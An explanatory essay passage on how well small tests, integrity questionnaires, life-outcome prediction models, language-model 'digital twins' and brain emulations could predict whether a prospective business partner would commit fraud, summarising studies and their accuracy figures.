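- Jan Potters and Jan Stoop (2016) paid some participants too much by bank transfer after an experiment, and then emailed to ask whether the amount was correct. Those who had cheated in the experiment were more likely to keep quiet about the overpayment.
- Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval (2018) recruited public transport passengers in France and found that fare-dodgers cheated more in laboratory tasks. However, fare-dodgers who cared about their image cheated less when the experimenter could check afterwards.
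- Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that cheating on a simple dice task predicted fraudulent absence from work among government nurses in India.

These situations are much closer to the partnership than a classroom test is, and the bank transfer is almost the same as a client overpaying by mistake. The results show that a small, artificial test can pick up something about real dishonesty, but only as a tendency across a group. The test could still be wrong about many of the individuals. The dishonesty was also petty, with modest consequences, and whether someone dodges fares may not predict whether they would steal from a friend or take the whole fund.

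### What integrity tests predict

Many employers use questionnaires called integrity tests to try to predict misconduct at work. Some include open questions about theft, such as how common the applicant thinks it is or whether he has ever stolen from an employer. Others measure traits such as impulsiveness, so their purpose is less obvious.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, combined 665 estimates of how well integrity tests work, based on 576,460 data points. They concluded that the tests were substantially useful for predicting misconduct such as theft, disciplinary problems and absence. They also estimated a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, which is high for a questionnaire. But in studies that tested real applicants and then measured their conduct without relying on self-reports, the tests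 predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone. Theft matters most here, and it is rarer and better hidden than lateness.

Much of the data came from companies that publish and sell the tests, so some researchers doubted the results. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) therefore did a new meta-analysis, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, with stricter rules for including studies. It covered 104 studies, which came in similar proportions from test publishers and independent researchers. The average correlation with misconduct at work was 0.26, or 0.32 after correcting for imperfect measurement of misconduct. The correlations with job performance were lower, at 0.12 and 0.15.

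The results also varied with who did the study and where the data came from:

| Outcome | Source of the evidence | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Studies by test publishers | 0.27 |
| Job performance | Studies by others | 0.12 |
| Misconduct | Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Misconduct | Other people's reports | 0.11 |
| Misconduct | Employee records | 0.15 |

The gap between publishers' figures and others' is for job performance. For misconduct, the large gap is between self-reports and all other measures. One explanation is that some people are more willing than others to admit to bad behaviour, both on the integrity test and when later asked about their conduct. The test would then partly predict candour. But supervisors and personnel files miss undiscovered theft, so the low figures based on them may understate how well the tests work. We can't work out from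 either kind of data how much of the gap comes from each cause.

The critics responded in the same journal. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data, included scales that were not integrity tests, and had important flaws in its methods. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, said the analysis had confirmed a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct, and blamed its more cautious conclusions on its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that they wanted to know how well the tests predict the behaviour of individual workers. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain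 from the 1993 analysis met their criteria for that question.

That reply explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the excluded 70% were wrong. The lower estimates are safer to use for the partnership, because you want to predict what one person does and can't rely on him to report it. All sides agree that the tests have some relationship with misconduct.

If you divide people in half by their test scores, and separately in half by their misconduct, a correlation of 0.32 means that about 60% of the people in the worse half on the test would also be in the worse half for misconduct, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If the test were useless, it would be 50%. With a correlation of 0.15, it is about 55%. So a method can sound impressive and still be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. A simulation wouldn't have to be very accurate to do better, at least in principle.

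### Predicting lives from thousands of facts

Perhaps questionnaires predict badly because they contain so little information. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes when they had much more. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, visited the families' homes and given psychological tests. The dataset had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine.

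Teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance (or "grit"), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They built their models using the answers for half of the families, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring. In total, 160 teams made valid submissions, and many used machine learning, meaning programs that learn patterns from the data.

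The organisers scored each team with a version of R-squared:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R-squared of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is under 3% smaller.

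Salganik and colleagues also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. The best submissions were only slightly better than this model, and many were worse. The teams' predictions resembled each other more than they resembled the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little. The language-model simulators in the previous section had the same problem, since they shared many of their errors.

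For eviction, job loss and job training, the prediction errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the others. A fraud by your partner is more like an eviction than a school grade, because it is a rare event that either happens or doesn't. A model that gives everyone a low probability of such an event can do well on average and still be badly wrong whenever the event happens, which is when you need the prediction.

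Still, a model with a low R-squared can be useful when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 2% of prospective partners are fraudulent, and a model predicts which ones with an R-squared of 0.05. If its probabilities are accurate on average, their standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about three percentage points. Some partners would therefore get forecasts several times the base rate of 2%. Those forecasts could help you decide whom to ask for a second signature, even though they couldn't tell you who will commit fraud.

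### Why the errors remained

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They focused on school grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer in each conversation did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

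They divide prediction error into two parts. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* everything in a person's record, and *f*(*X*) the forecast that a model makes from that record. Then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

where E means the average over people. The first term on the right is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no method can predict differences between people who look exactly the same in the data. The second term, learning error, is how far the forecast is from the true average for people with that record. A better method or more cases can reduce it.

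"Irreducible" here means irreducible with those particular data. The interviews revealed several reasons for this. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a happy childhood, but after the survey at age nine her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. No data from before the age of nine could have included these events. Charles, who attended an online school, had predicted grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs.

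In other cases, the information existed but the survey didn't collect it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a while, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. The model predicted grades of 3.04 for Lola, and she got 3.75. The survey did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest option, "not very close". But her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, and the model couldn't distinguish her from children who were merely distant from their mothers. It predicted grades of 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

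Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because each family seemed to need different ones. Adding variables also makes learning harder. Even a model restricted to 1,000 variables and the interactions between pairs of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had school grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but might increase the learning error. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error.

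Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal for predictions of this kind, though they studied only one outcome in depth. They allow for exceptions when the period is very short, such as a day, or when the same outcome in the past predicts the future one well. A partner who has already embezzled from two firms is an example of the second exception. Most candidates have no such record, either because they are honest or because nobody has caught them.

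### What a faithful copy would escape

Hartshorne and May's two correlations give a rough estimate of how much modelling a child's reactions to situations could improve prediction. If different tests correlate at 0.2 and near-identical ones at 0.8, general honesty would account for 20% of the variance in a single act, the child's reaction to that type of situation for another 60%, and whatever differed between the two days for the remaining 20%. A perfect measure of general honesty would then correlate with a single act at only √0.2, or 0.45, while a model that also reproduced the reaction to the situation could reach √0.8, or 0.89. The exact figures deserve little weight, because children may have been unusually consistent in how they used answer keys, and adults handling large sums may be quite different from children in the 1920s. But the if-then profiles from the summer camp also suggest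 that a lot of stable, personal behaviour lies in how people react to particular situations.

A model built from records can only learn your partner's reaction to a situation if he has been in similar ones and somebody recorded what he did. If he has never been close to insolvency, the prediction has to be based on other people who have, and it is then subject to the same learning error that the 160 teams could not overcome. A faithful copy of him doesn't need data from other people. Placed in the failing business, it would do what he would do, even if that depended on an odd combination of his pride, his brother's debts and something a former boss did to him. The copy would include these influences even if no survey had asked about them, just as Hennessey's copy would remember in full what her mother had said to her, whichever box she had ticked.

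Lola's case is less simple. Her copy would remember the neighbour, but unless someone knew about the neighbour and included her in the simulated mornings, the copy would miss school when the real Lola did not. So an unrecorded fact about a person's surroundings can still spoil the forecast, but now through poor environment fidelity.

A copy of Bella at nine wouldn't have foreseen her father's death either. You could run the copy through futures in which he lives and futures in which he dies, and learn how his death would affect her schoolwork. To forecast her schoolwork, you would still need death rates for men like him, just as you needed an outside figure for insolvency. You also still couldn't predict the part of your partner's conduct that varies from day to day.

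A digital twin is built from the same kind of material as the record-based models, so it has the same gaps, including anything the person concealed. One advantage it has over a formula fitted to 2,121 children is that its language model has already learned from an enormous amount of writing about how people behave when they are in debt, afraid or unobserved. That might reduce the learning error, but it might also make the twin behave like a typical person in that position, even though it was built to show how your partner differs from one.

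## How well do language-model copies predict what a particular person does?

Research teams at Stanford and Columbia have each built digital twins of more than a thousand Americans and compared the twins' answers with those of the real people. The Stanford twins predicted opinions and personality fairly well. But they barely predicted which people would share money or return money entrusted to them, and a fraud test depends on telling those people apart from the rest.

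### How to build a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of the process in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which the Stanford team revised in 2026 with a newer language model. They recruited 1,052 adults who roughly matched the American population. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked questions from an existing sociology project and made up follow-up questions. The script begins with the person's life story and moves on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest.

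Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for small sums, and completed five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so that the researchers could measure how consistently each person responded.

To make a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript, with about 6,500 words from the participant, into a prompt for the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to imitate that person. The prompt also contained up to four questions, without the person's answers. Other twins got five demographic facts, a paragraph that the person had written about themselves, the person's other survey answers, or those answers and the interview together. For most survey questions, a twin was right if it picked the same option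 as the person.

To keep the prompt from giving away the answer, the researchers removed each target question from the survey material, and for personality they removed every question about the same trait. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script. Even so, the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the model presumably relies on what similar people tend to say.

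Building a twin this way doesn't change the language model. Your partner's twin and yours would be the same model given different documents, so it would use the same defaults for anything the documents don't cover.

### Predicting survey answers

The table gives the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column shows each figure divided by 79.5%, the share of their own answers that people repeated two weeks later.

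| Method | Same answer as the person | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin from a self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% |
| Twin from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from both | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everyone the most common answer, without knowing anything about anyone, would reach 75% of people's own consistency, so a twin that reaches 92% is less impressive than it sounds. It makes more sense to measure how much twins improve on the most common answer. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above that baseline. The interview twins closed half of this gap and the combined twins two thirds.

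That is still impressive, because the twins had no examples of how other people answered the target question. Park and colleagues compared them with a conventional machine-learning program trained, for each question, on about 840 other participants' answers to it and their other survey answers. It scored 72.6%, about the same as the combined twins. The Fragile Families teams had struggled because they had too few families to learn from. A language model's general knowledge of people seems to make up for much of that shortage of examples, at least for opinions. This matters for predicting fraud, because nobody could compare the simulated and real conduct of 840 people in your partner's position.

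The twins also did better than the model's default answers for people who gave unusual answers. The defaults came from running the same prompt with no information about the person. When a combined twin's answer differed from the default, it matched the real person's 67% of the time, while the default matched in at most a quarter of those cases. Twins built only from demographic facts gave answers much closer to the default than to the person's.

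Most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. Replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, and randomly deleting 80% of the interview lowered it to 67.1%. So a good language model could predict much of what a person thinks about topics like taxes or religion from a fairly short conversation.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The study's design and first analyses came before the company, but results from people without a financial interest are also worth looking for, as with the test publishers in the previous section.

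### Predicting what people do with money

The five economic games most resemble the partnership. In the trust game, a first player decides how much of a sum to send to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Like your partner, the second player holds money that somebody else entrusted to him and can keep it. On average, second players returned 47% of what they received. In the other games, players divided a sum with someone who had no say, contributed to a shared pot, or chose whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

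To choose a partner, you need to know whether the people whose twins return more money are the people who really return more. Park and colleagues measured this as a correlation across people for each game:

| Game | Interview twin | Combined twin | Person's own choice two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given away | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
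| Share returned in the trust game | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Contribution to the shared pot | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

With a correlation of 0.13, a person whose interview twin is in the meaner half would have about a 54% chance of being in the meaner half too, compared with 50% for guessing. Integrity tests predicted the misconduct in employee records about as well. A prediction based on what the person did in the same game two weeks earlier would be right about 66% of the time.

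People's choices in these games are fairly inconsistent, which limits how well any method can predict them. The average retest correlation is 0.44, so even a perfect measure of the stable part of someone's choices would correlate with a single choice at only about √0.44, or 0.66. The twins' average correlation was 0.11, so they missed most of what was predictable about these people.

In absolute terms, the twins did no better than predicting the population average for everyone. With every choice on a scale from 0 to 1, that prediction had a mean error of 0.28, compared with 0.29 for combined twins and 0.27 for twins built from demographic facts. Two hours of conversation and a long survey, which had helped a lot with predicting opinions, didn't help here.

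Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. That fits the integrity tests, which predicted employees' own reports of misconduct much better than anyone else's reports of it. The correlation is likewise much lower for the games, which compare a self-description with conduct, than for the survey and the personality test, which compare one self-description with another. The games are noisier, which must explain part of the drop, but correcting for noise only raises the interview twins' average from 0.11 to 0.19.

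### Running the same twin again

The Stanford team also ran some twins twice. In the economic games, the combined twins made the same choice 87% of the time, while the people they were modeled on did so 53% of the time. On the General Social Survey, the figures were 95% for the twins and 80% for the people.

This is a problem for anyone who estimates *p*(*s*), the chance that your partner commits fraud in a given situation, by repeating the situation and counting. If his twin returns the overpayment in 990 of 1,000 identical runs, that mostly reflects how consistently the language model responds to the same prompt, and your partner may be much less predictable. The estimate can also change with the model. GPT-4o, which the team used for its first analysis, repeated its survey answers about as often as people did, so switching to another company's model might give you a different *p*(*s*)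 for the same man.

It may be better to ask the model for a probability. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had the model state how likely the person was to choose each survey option. They scored it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, where an option counts as 1 if the person chose it and 0 otherwise. The improvement over a simple forecast is

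skill = 1 − (Brier score of the twin) / (Brier score of always stating the sample's own percentages)

A skill of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no improvement. The combined twins scored 0.28 and the demographic twins 0.03. The probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that options given a 30% chance were chosen about 30% of the time. On survey questions, one stated probability could therefore be more informative than a thousand repeated runs. It is not known whether the same would hold for returning money, and the results of the games give little reason for optimism.

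### Accuracy without correlation

The Columbia team started from a public data set that Olivier Toubia and colleagues described in *Twin-2K-500* (2025). About 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Twins built from those answers predicted the same people's answers to held-out questions with 87% of the accuracy of retesting those people. Many of the held-out questions came from well-known experiments that may have appeared in a language model's training data.

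Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people. The team registered the outcomes in advance and gave each twin the same questions its human counterpart had answered.

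They used two measures. Individual-level accuracy is

1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (length of the answer scale)

so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation across people measures whether the twins reproduce who scores higher and who lower on a question.

| What the program knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
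|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, because two answers on the same scale are rarely at opposite ends. The language model adds about 0.1 without knowing anything about the person. The 500 answers add only 0.002 over demographic facts, which could be chance. They raise the correlation, but only to about 0.20.

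Here is an invented example of how these measures can give different results. Five prospective partners rate how acceptable it is to keep a client's overpayment, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Two programs predict their ratings.

| Candidate | Real answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Erik | 6 | 1 | 9 |

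Program A is off by 1.2 points on average, so its accuracy is 0.88, but its correlation with the real answers is zero, and it rates Erik as no worse than Ben. Program B is three points too high for everyone, so its accuracy is only 0.70, but its correlation is 1, and Erik clearly stands out. Program B is much more useful, because if you knew from real people that its answers ran three points too high, you could subtract three and have a perfect forecast. No similar correction would fix Program A, because its answers contain no information about who is different.

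### Why the two teams' results fit together

Stanford's early figure of about 85% and Columbia's correlation of 0.20 can both be right, because they measure different things. The 85% is the copies' accuracy as a share of people's consistency in repeating their own answers. Always guessing the most common answer scores about 75% on that measure, as the first table showed.

The teams also calculated their main correlations differently. Park and colleagues correlated each person's scores with their twin's across several traits or games. A twin can do well on this measure by reproducing patterns common to nearly everyone, such as being more generous in some games than in others. Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with their twins' across people, separately for each question. The Stanford supplement reports both calculations for the interview twins. The correlation for personality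 is 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people, and the corresponding figures for the economic games are 0.48 and 0.11.

Measured across people, the Stanford twins do well on some subjects and badly on others, and Columbia's average of 0.20 over many new topics falls between those results. The choice of subjects probably explains much of the remaining difference. Questions in the General Social Survey resemble each other, so a person's answers to some are a good guide to the rest. Knowing 500 things about someone's personality and reasoning is less help in predicting whether they would share a particular news article. The partnership's case is closer to Columbia's, since a fraud scenario would also be unlike anything in the twin's material.

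A better language model might not help much either. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. They also trained conventional programs on real people's answers to each new question, using the same 500 background answers as inputs. Even when these programs were trained on 650 people, the correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the background answers contain limited information about what people do in new situations. Much of the error was irreducible with those data, in the sense that Lundberg and colleagues used the term for the Fragile Families data.

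Another approach is to train a language model on behaviour rather than give it a description of one person. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur (2025) on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, and it predicts the choices of new participants well. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues objected that it is much less lifelike when it has to generate behaviour itself, as a simulation requires. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their twins on Centaur than when they used GPT, though they note that Centaur's older base model or the way they formatted the questions might be the cause.

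### How the twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and found five.

The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the language model's default answers than to those of the people the twins represented. The answers were also stereotyped, close to those of twins given only demographic facts. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

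The last two patterns are the most troubling for a fraud test. The twins were too optimistic about people and technology. They were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and they rated online tracking as less intrusive. They were also too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes.

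Someone who steals from a business often reasons badly. He may tell himself that he is only borrowing the money, or that next month's sales will cover it, long after the accounts show that they won't. A twin that calculates the risks correctly might leave the money alone for a reason that would never occur to him, or it might take the money whenever theft pays, even when shame would have stopped him. The twin's excess rationality could therefore make the simulated fraud rate too high or too low, so you couldn't correct it by adding a fixed amount.

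Copies can make the opposite error when an experiment is famous. The Columbia twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result. If you simulated your partner facing a temptation that resembled a famous study of cheating, the model might repeat the study's findings instead of predicting your partner's behaviour.

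The twins' correlations with people were also lower on questions where one answer looks better to others, and the twins seemed to lean towards that answer. Whether you would steal from your business partner is clearly a question of this kind.

### What twins say about trust and what they do

Park and colleagues asked the same twins and people whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful, and then had them play the trust game. The first column of figures is their combined score on those questions, from −1 to 1. The second is the average share of their money that they sent to a stranger.

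| Group | Opinion of other people | Share sent |
|---|---|---|
| Twins from demographic facts | −0.02 | 54% |
| Twins from a self-written paragraph | +0.08 | 59% |
| Twins from survey answers | +0.12 | 52% |
| Twins from interviews | −0.24 | 51% |
| Twins from both | −0.05 | 52% |
| Real participants | −0.16 | 68% |

The real participants expressed a fairly low opinion of others but sent strangers about two thirds of their money in the game. Four of the five kinds of twin expressed a higher opinion of others than the participants did, yet sent less. The fifth kind, the interview twins, expressed a lower opinion and also sent less.

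The most likely explanation is that the copies fall back on the language model's default behavior. With no information about the person, the model sends 50%, and all five averages are close to that. Its answers about human nature have a different source, perhaps training that rewards agreeable opinions, so they need not match the amount it sends. People also act in ways that don't match their opinions, but the mismatch varies from person to person. A copy could reproduce your partner's opinions exactly and still handle money as the model does by default.

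These are averages for whole groups, so they don't show whether the individual twins with the highest opinion of others also sent the most. The game also measures willingness to trust, whereas you need a partner who is trustworthy. Still, the comparison is a good reason to ignore a twin's description of its own honesty. You would have to give the twin access to simulated accounts and watch what it did, and even then your partner might act differently.

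Training on people's actual choices didn't solve this. The Stanford team trained another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and game choices. Its average error in the games was lower, at 0.24, but only because it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. It sent 90% of the money in the trust game, so like Program A in the example, it would have predicted that almost everybody is generous.

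### Predicting the effect of a safeguard

Running a twin might show which rules would keep people honest, even if it can't identify who is honest. You could run it with and without a rule requiring a second signature on payments, then compare the results. Zerhoudi's survey results suggested that such a comparison is more reliable than an absolute rate, since errors common to both runs cancel out.

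The psychology experiments in the Stanford study measured how much a change in the situation altered people's responses, then measured the same thing in the twins. The combined twins got the order of the effects about right. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92, though that figure is very uncertain because there were only five experiments. But the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. In an experiment on whether having power makes people trust others less, the real effect was 0.33 standard deviations and the twins' effect was 1.62. Twins built from demographic facts reacted even more mechanically. In one experiment, all 513 of them in one condition chose the same option, compared with one of the 539 in the other condition.

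So the errors don't cancel. A twin seems to react to whatever differs between two versions of a situation as if that difference were what is being tested. Requiring a second signature might make your partner's twin scrupulously honest but your partner only slightly more careful. If you relied on the simulation, you would probably overestimate how well the safeguard protects you.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether twins that show a realistic average effect also predict anything about individuals. Using the Twin-2K-500 data, they reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments. For each one, they compared the size of the effect in people and in twins, then checked whether people who scored above the average for their condition had twins that also did.

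| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation between individuals and their twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a choice (framing) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Influence of an arbitrary number (anchoring) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Influence of money already spent (sunk cost) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Judging by proportion saved rather than number | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The twins in the framing experiment gave a realistic average but no information about individuals. The highest individual-level correlation came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the effect wrong. The median correlation across all 12 experiments was 0.028, counting one experiment as zero because the twins' answers didn't vary within either condition.

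Wang and colleagues also worked out how many human participants such twins could replace. If you have real answers from some people and unlimited twin predictions for others, combining them can shrink the variance of an estimate by a factor of at most 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the individual correlation. Suppose a study has recruited only 90% of the people it needs. Its variance is then 1/0.9 times too large, so the twins can make up the difference only if

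(1 − *ρ*²)/0.9 ≤ 1, which means *ρ* ≥ √0.1 ≈ 0.316

None of the experiments reached that level. In simulations based on the real sample sizes, the twins never made up for the missing 10%.

The 500 background questions might have been irrelevant to those experiments, so Wang and colleagues tried a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where the twins' known party membership bears directly on the answer. The best of six language models reached an average correlation of 0.22. Newer models came closer to people's average answers than older ones from the same developer, but in one family the individual correlation fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187. A newer model may therefore match average answers more closely without being better at predicting a particular person.

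Real data can fix some of this. With answers from 500 people, the researchers reduced one model's average error from about 47 points to under 4. That supports the earlier idea of correcting a fraud simulation with data on people who have already controlled someone else's money. But the correction only moves the average, so it won't help the twins distinguish a future embezzler from an honest bookkeeper if they couldn't already.

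### What remains untested

Participants had little at stake in any of these studies. In the Stanford games, they could earn a bonus of up to $10, and their choices had no consequences for their jobs, marriages or debts. Larger stakes might make people easier to predict, because they would think more carefully, or more difficult to predict, because few have faced such a choice before.

The studies also measured ordinary behaviour. Most people return some money in a trust game, and survey researchers have little use for a question that 98% of people answer the same way. Fraud is rare, and the twins are weakest on whatever makes a person unusual. In the games, the combined twins' choices varied only about half as much as people's. Extreme cases are the first to go missing, so a set of twins could resemble a population quite well without including anyone who would steal.

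Perhaps the biggest gap is that the participants had little reason to lie about themselves, while your prospective partner might. They were paid regardless of what they said, and no one would refuse them a partnership over their answers. Your partner would know why you wanted the interview. If he has something to hide, he can spend two hours describing a careful, generous man, and the language model will imitate that man. Better models would make this problem worse in one respect, because they would follow the false description more closely.

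Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by offering some participants a reward for convincing a reader of their interview that they are trustworthy. They could then build twins from those interviews and compare how much the twins and the people return in a trust game. If the correlation fell from 0.13 to zero, the method would be useless for choosing a partner. The correlation might even turn negative if the least honest people gave the most convincing interviews.

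The alternative is to build the copy from things your business partner did before he had any reason to impress you. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to self-descriptions, and mention earlier work that predicted people's later actions from a record of their everyday computer use. For your partner, the record could be old emails, bank statements and expense claims. He would have to agree to hand them over, and he could still leave some out. A careful embezzler would also have made his records look much like an honest man's to hide the theft.

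## Would a copy of the brain settle the matter?

A careful embezzler can keep a theft out of his emails and accounts, but he still remembers it, and an emulation of his brain would include that memory.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between emulating a brain and imitating a person with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if you asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would either have the memory or tell you that it didn't. They expect the diary model to fail in new situations for the same reason. A chance to take over a company's bank account would be a new situation for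 most people.

### How much detail a copy needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that Shulman relied on, lists eleven levels of detail at which a program could model a brain. The right-hand column gives the roadmap's rough estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the program keeps track of | Operations per second |
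|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Broad mental functions, or connections between brain regions | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons and the state of the synapses (junctions) between them | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
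| 7–9 | Proteins, their states and their positions in the cell | 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where an informal poll pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped something coarser would be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the scale, thought capturing what is specific to one person's brain would require at least level 4 and probably level 6.

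An emulation that leaves out detail below some level of the brain assumes that simple rules can replace that detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, so you can emulate an old one by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons. A turbulent fluid lacks it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked it too. Even if the brain has it, the level chosen can't be very coarse, since experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating one neuron.

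The roadmap also requires a successful emulation of an individual to resemble that person's brain more than anyone else's and to keep most of his memories and skills. A stricter standard is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know him can't tell the copy's responses from his. Neither standard would be enough for you, because a copy could resemble your partner more than it resembles anyone else and still be less likely to steal than he is, and his friends can't judge how he behaves alone with the accounts when they have never seen it.

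### From flies to people

Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has around 300 neurons, and several for the adult fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

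Researchers have used the fly maps to build models of the whole brain that predict which circuits control feeding and grooming. In one of these, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave more than 125,000 simulated neurons the connections of a real fly's brain and a simple rule for when to fire. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly identified neurons that flies need to start feeding. But all healthy flies share these reflexes, so predicting them doesn't show that a model captures how one fly differs from another, the kind of difference you would want a model of your partner to capture.

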